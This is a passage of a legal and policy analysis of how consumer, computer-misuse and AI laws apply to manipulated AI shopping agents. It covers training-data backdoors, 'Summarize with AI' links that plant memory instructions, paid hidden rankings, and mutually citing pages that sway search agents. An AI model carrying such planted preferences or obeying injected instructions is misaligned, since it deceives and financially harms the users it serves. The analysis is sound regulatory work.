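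The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who intentionally damage one by sending it code or data. A hacker who breaks into a training system plainly violates it. A contractor whom the developer invited to submit data is a harder case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person entitled to open a file does not break the act by opening it for an improper purpose. Prosecutors could still argue that the contractor intentionally damaged the model, but how the act applies to generative AI is uncertain, as Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar discuss in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*

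A British shop whose agent was attacked would probably still be responsible to its customers, even though the shop is a victim too. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if somebody else built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the CMA has enforcement powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA expects businesses to test agents, monitor them and fix problems quickly, for example by refining their prompts. A new prompt would not remove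 a backdoor from the model's weights, so a shop that found one would probably have to withdraw the agent.

American law is less clear about the shop. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that steer the output of their AI systems. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington on Inside Privacy, explains that the FTC would treat intentional steering towards undisclosed objectives as possible deception and would generally not pursue errors caused by technical limits. An outsider's backdoor fits neither description, because the outsider intended the bias but the company did not.

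The FTC could instead call careless vetting of data or models an unfair practice, as it has done with companies that failed to protect customers' personal data. It would have to show that the injury to customers is substantial, that they could not reasonably avoid it, and that no benefit outweighs it. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury.

The EU's AI Act is the only law discussed here that explicitly mentions data poisoning. Article 15, which applies only to *high-risk* systems, requires providers to protect them against attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

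A shopping agent would not count as high-risk, because the stand-alone category does not cover recommending consumer goods. The category does include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so an agent that ranks job applicants would normally count. The same poisoned traces could therefore lead to a breach of a specific duty if they made a hiring agent favour one recruitment agency's candidates, but not if they made a shopping agent favour one brand of shoe.

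A customer who overpaid could not use the EU's new product liability directive either. From 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and makes it easier to claim compensation for a defect, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data.

### A seller plants an instruction in a user's assistant

With the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found, the seller deceives the user. The deception is unusually easy to prove because the text of the link names the company that benefits. The seller is also the obvious party to hold liable, since it put the button on its own site.

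Nobody has measured how often these links changed a recommendation, but that matters little to a regulator, who would not have to show that any link worked. US deception law tests whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly tests whether a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A customer suing for compensation would have a harder time, because they would need to show that the planted memory caused a particular purchase.

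Computer-misuse law is a weaker tool here, since the user opens the link. A recent case about shopping agents could help sellers. In March 2026 a judge granted Amazon an injunction to stop Perplexity's Comet agent from using customers' Amazon accounts, as Cooley reports in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A federal appeals court vacated the injunction about five months later. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. A seller could use this reasoning to argue that the user who clicked the button sent the prompt. The user could reply that they agreed only to a summary. The court did not have to decide this, because nobody had planted an instruction in Comet.

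The law is weaker against promotion that anyone can read. According to The Atlantic, as reported by Search Engine Journal (2026), Shopify has published dozens of lists of the best e-commerce platforms, all ranking Shopify first, and ChatGPT cited those lists when it recommended Shopify. Praise for one's own product is usually lawful opinion, and readers of Shopify's site can see who wrote the lists, but people who get the recommendation from an assistant may not notice its source. Search Engine Journal uses the word "poisoning" only for hidden instructions that persist without the user's consent, and deception laws are easy to apply to roughly the same cases.

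Courts can also hold toolmakers liable. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) reports that a Hangzhou court found two companies liable for unfair competition because their AI writing tools produced fake recommendations for a social media platform. The court ordered them to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. A similar claim might succeed against the makers of software that generates memory-planting buttons. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* reports that Chinese regulators have paid more attention to fake web content written to sway chatbots since the state broadcaster exposed firms that sell it.

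### A developer or platform sells a hidden preference

If the company that runs the assistant takes secret payments to steer its recommendations, it deceives its own users. Existing law covers this case best, but most of the evidence is inside the company.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies the ban on deception to recommendations, include the example of a website that ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher places. The FTC considers those rankings deceptive even if the site never claims to be independent, and both the site and a manufacturer that pays may be liable. A general notice that the site receives payments would not be enough, because the payments determine the order. This reasoning carries over easily to an assistant that recommends products. In an older blog post, summarised in Mondaq's *FTC warns companies about generative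 AI*, the FTC applies the principle directly to AI, saying that users should know if a commercial relationship is steering them to a product.

The FTC's 2026 proposed policy statement would add less than it first appears to. The press release refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives", although Covington's summary says the theory covers ideological or other objectives. The FTC took comments until 31 July and has not finalized the statement. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed agrees that a company's motive is irrelevant and that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate. But he objects that the FTC infers an industry-wide promise of the best possible answer from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". He argues that the FTC needs evidence of what consumers understood, such as surveys, to show an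 implied promise of that kind.

Sayyed also notes that many requests have no single accurate answer. He would limit the theory to things that can be checked, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. An agent that buys $690 sneakers for a customer with an $80 budget would fail that test, but one that always picks the same brand from several suitable pairs might pass. An express promise would solve much of this problem. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that ads do not influence answers, and that specific public statement would be false if a secret payment did influence them.

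Free-speech objections are also weaker against a rule limited to payments. The digital rights group EFF (2026) joined Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in urging the FTC to withdraw the proposal, partly because it would let the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC would not have to make that judgement to require a notice that a seller paid for a recommendation. US courts give the government more room to compel factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce than to compel other speech, and Sayyed relies on this distinction.

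The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans some practices in all circumstances, so an authority need not show any effect on consumers. One of them is providing search results without clearly disclosing payment for a higher ranking. This ban fits an assistant that answers with a list of products well, but the provider of an agent that buys a pair of shoes without showing the customer any results could argue that it does not apply.

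The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, would directly regulate buying agents. According to William Fry, its Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen to confirm none. A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate certain cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*.

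Article 26 has gaps that matter for backdoors. It appears not to cover assistants that only give advice, or financial services. It also depends on payment to the provider, so in the BadRec scenario, where an engineer privately sells the trigger to retailers, the provider has nothing to disclose. The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

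The Digital Markets Act bars designated *gatekeepers*, the largest platform companies, from ranking their own products above similar ones from rivals. It would cover a gatekeeper's assistant that favoured the company's own brand, if the assistant was part of a service the Commission had designated. It is less suited to a preference sold to an outside brand. Violations are easier to prove under the Act because gatekeepers have to demonstrate that they comply and the Commission can demand access to their data and algorithms.

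The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendment left it in place. It covers systems that use manipulation or deception to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A hidden preference for one brand of shoes would rarely cause such harm, but one that steered people's savings into a fraudulent investment could.

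The CMA's guidance gives the example of a service whose AI agent finds the cheapest deals. Under the guidance, the business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) interprets the CMA's position to mean that an agent that steers consumers against their economic interests is likely to breach the law.

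### Rules that platforms set themselves

Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine. Google made this explicit on 15 May 2026, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the change applied existing rules and added no new ones. Google can penalize violations with a lower ranking or removal from the results, without having to prove payment or intent in court.

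The easiest rules to enforce target the least effective attacks. Google bans text that human visitors cannot see, but hidden text almost never worked on the search agents that Chen and colleagues tested. Their most successful attack used three readable pages that cited one another. Google also bans mass-produced pages and networks of sites created to disguise them, but three pages might be too few to attract attention. Google's policies do not bind other companies' assistants, although agents that search through Google cannot find pages it has removed.

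Makers of assistants have relied more on software changes than on published rules for sellers. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft is tightening its defences and that most mainstream assistants now let users see their saved memories. Users can then delete entries they do not recognise, but only if they check. A seller who builds a link may have no contract with the assistant's maker, in which case the maker's main sanction is to block the link.

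Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malware and unsafe code, but not for brand preferences. The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed every scan. Online shops also have rules for agents. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site, but they don't cover which sellers an agent favours.

### What an enforcer would have to show

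| Rule | Whom it binds | What an enforcer has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 (deception) | Businesses | A misleading claim or omission that matters to consumers; no intent needed | In force; statement on AI steering proposed |
| CFAA | Anyone | Unauthorised access or intentional damage | In force; its application to AI is uncertain |
| EU ban on undisclosed paid ranking | Businesses | Payment for a higher place | In force |
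| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Providers of buying agents | Payment to the provider or a conflict of interest | Proposed |
| Digital Markets Act, self-preferencing | Designated gatekeepers | Better treatment of the gatekeeper's own products | In force |
| AI Act, manipulation | Providers and users of AI systems | A manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm | In force |
| AI Act, data poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | Inadequate protection | From 2 December 2027 |
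| UK Act of 2024 | Businesses | A misleading or otherwise unfair practice likely to affect a decision | In force |

A backdoor hides most of the facts listed in the third column. Sales records can show that an agent favours one seller but not why, so evidence for the rest has to come from outside the model, such as a contract, a bank transfer, a message or a witness.

Poor odds of detection also weaken the fines. If *p* is the chance that an authority discovers and proves a hidden preference and *F* is the fine, a company that thinks only about money will sell the preference whenever its gain *G* satisfies

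$$G > p\,F$$

The maximum British fine is 10% of turnover. If a company had a 5% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be 0.5% of turnover, so secret commissions worth 1% of turnover would still be profitable. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out compensation and lost reputation, which could cost a well-known company more than the fine.

### New duties, or better use of old ones

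The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and build in automatic logging. Lawmakers could extend those duties to agents that buy or recommend. A record of who supplied each batch of training traces would show a shop harmed by poisoned data whom to pursue. A log of each choice and the options the agent saw would let an investigator measure the bias even after the company had replaced the model. Auditors would also need access to the weights and training data, because in Lamerton and Roger's tests, questioning a model revealed almost nothing about planted loyalties.

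The opposite view is that deception law already covers the conduct and regulators mainly need to enforce it. Sayyed notes that the FTC has acted under Section 5 against companies such as DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI lawyer, and he sees no need to change the analysis for specific claims that can be proved false. He recommends that the FTC first use its power to demand reports from companies to learn what they promise and whether hidden steering happens. New paperwork would also burden honest shops, including small ones, while an attacker could supply false records. Purchase logs are sensitive, and nobody has yet confirmed a commercial backdoor in a deployed model.

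The disagreement depends largely on whether the payment leaves evidence. A platform that sells preference to dozens of brands needs contracts, invoices and staff, so an authority with ordinary investigative powers has a fair chance of finding evidence. Sellers behind planted links leave it in the links themselves. An engineer who takes one private payment, or a supplier who biases a few dozen traces, may leave almost none, and no rule in the table requires the operator of a shopping agent to keep records that would expose them. Requiring operators to keep supplier records and choice logs for a fixed period would be the cheapest way to fill that gap, since a careful operator needs both anyway.
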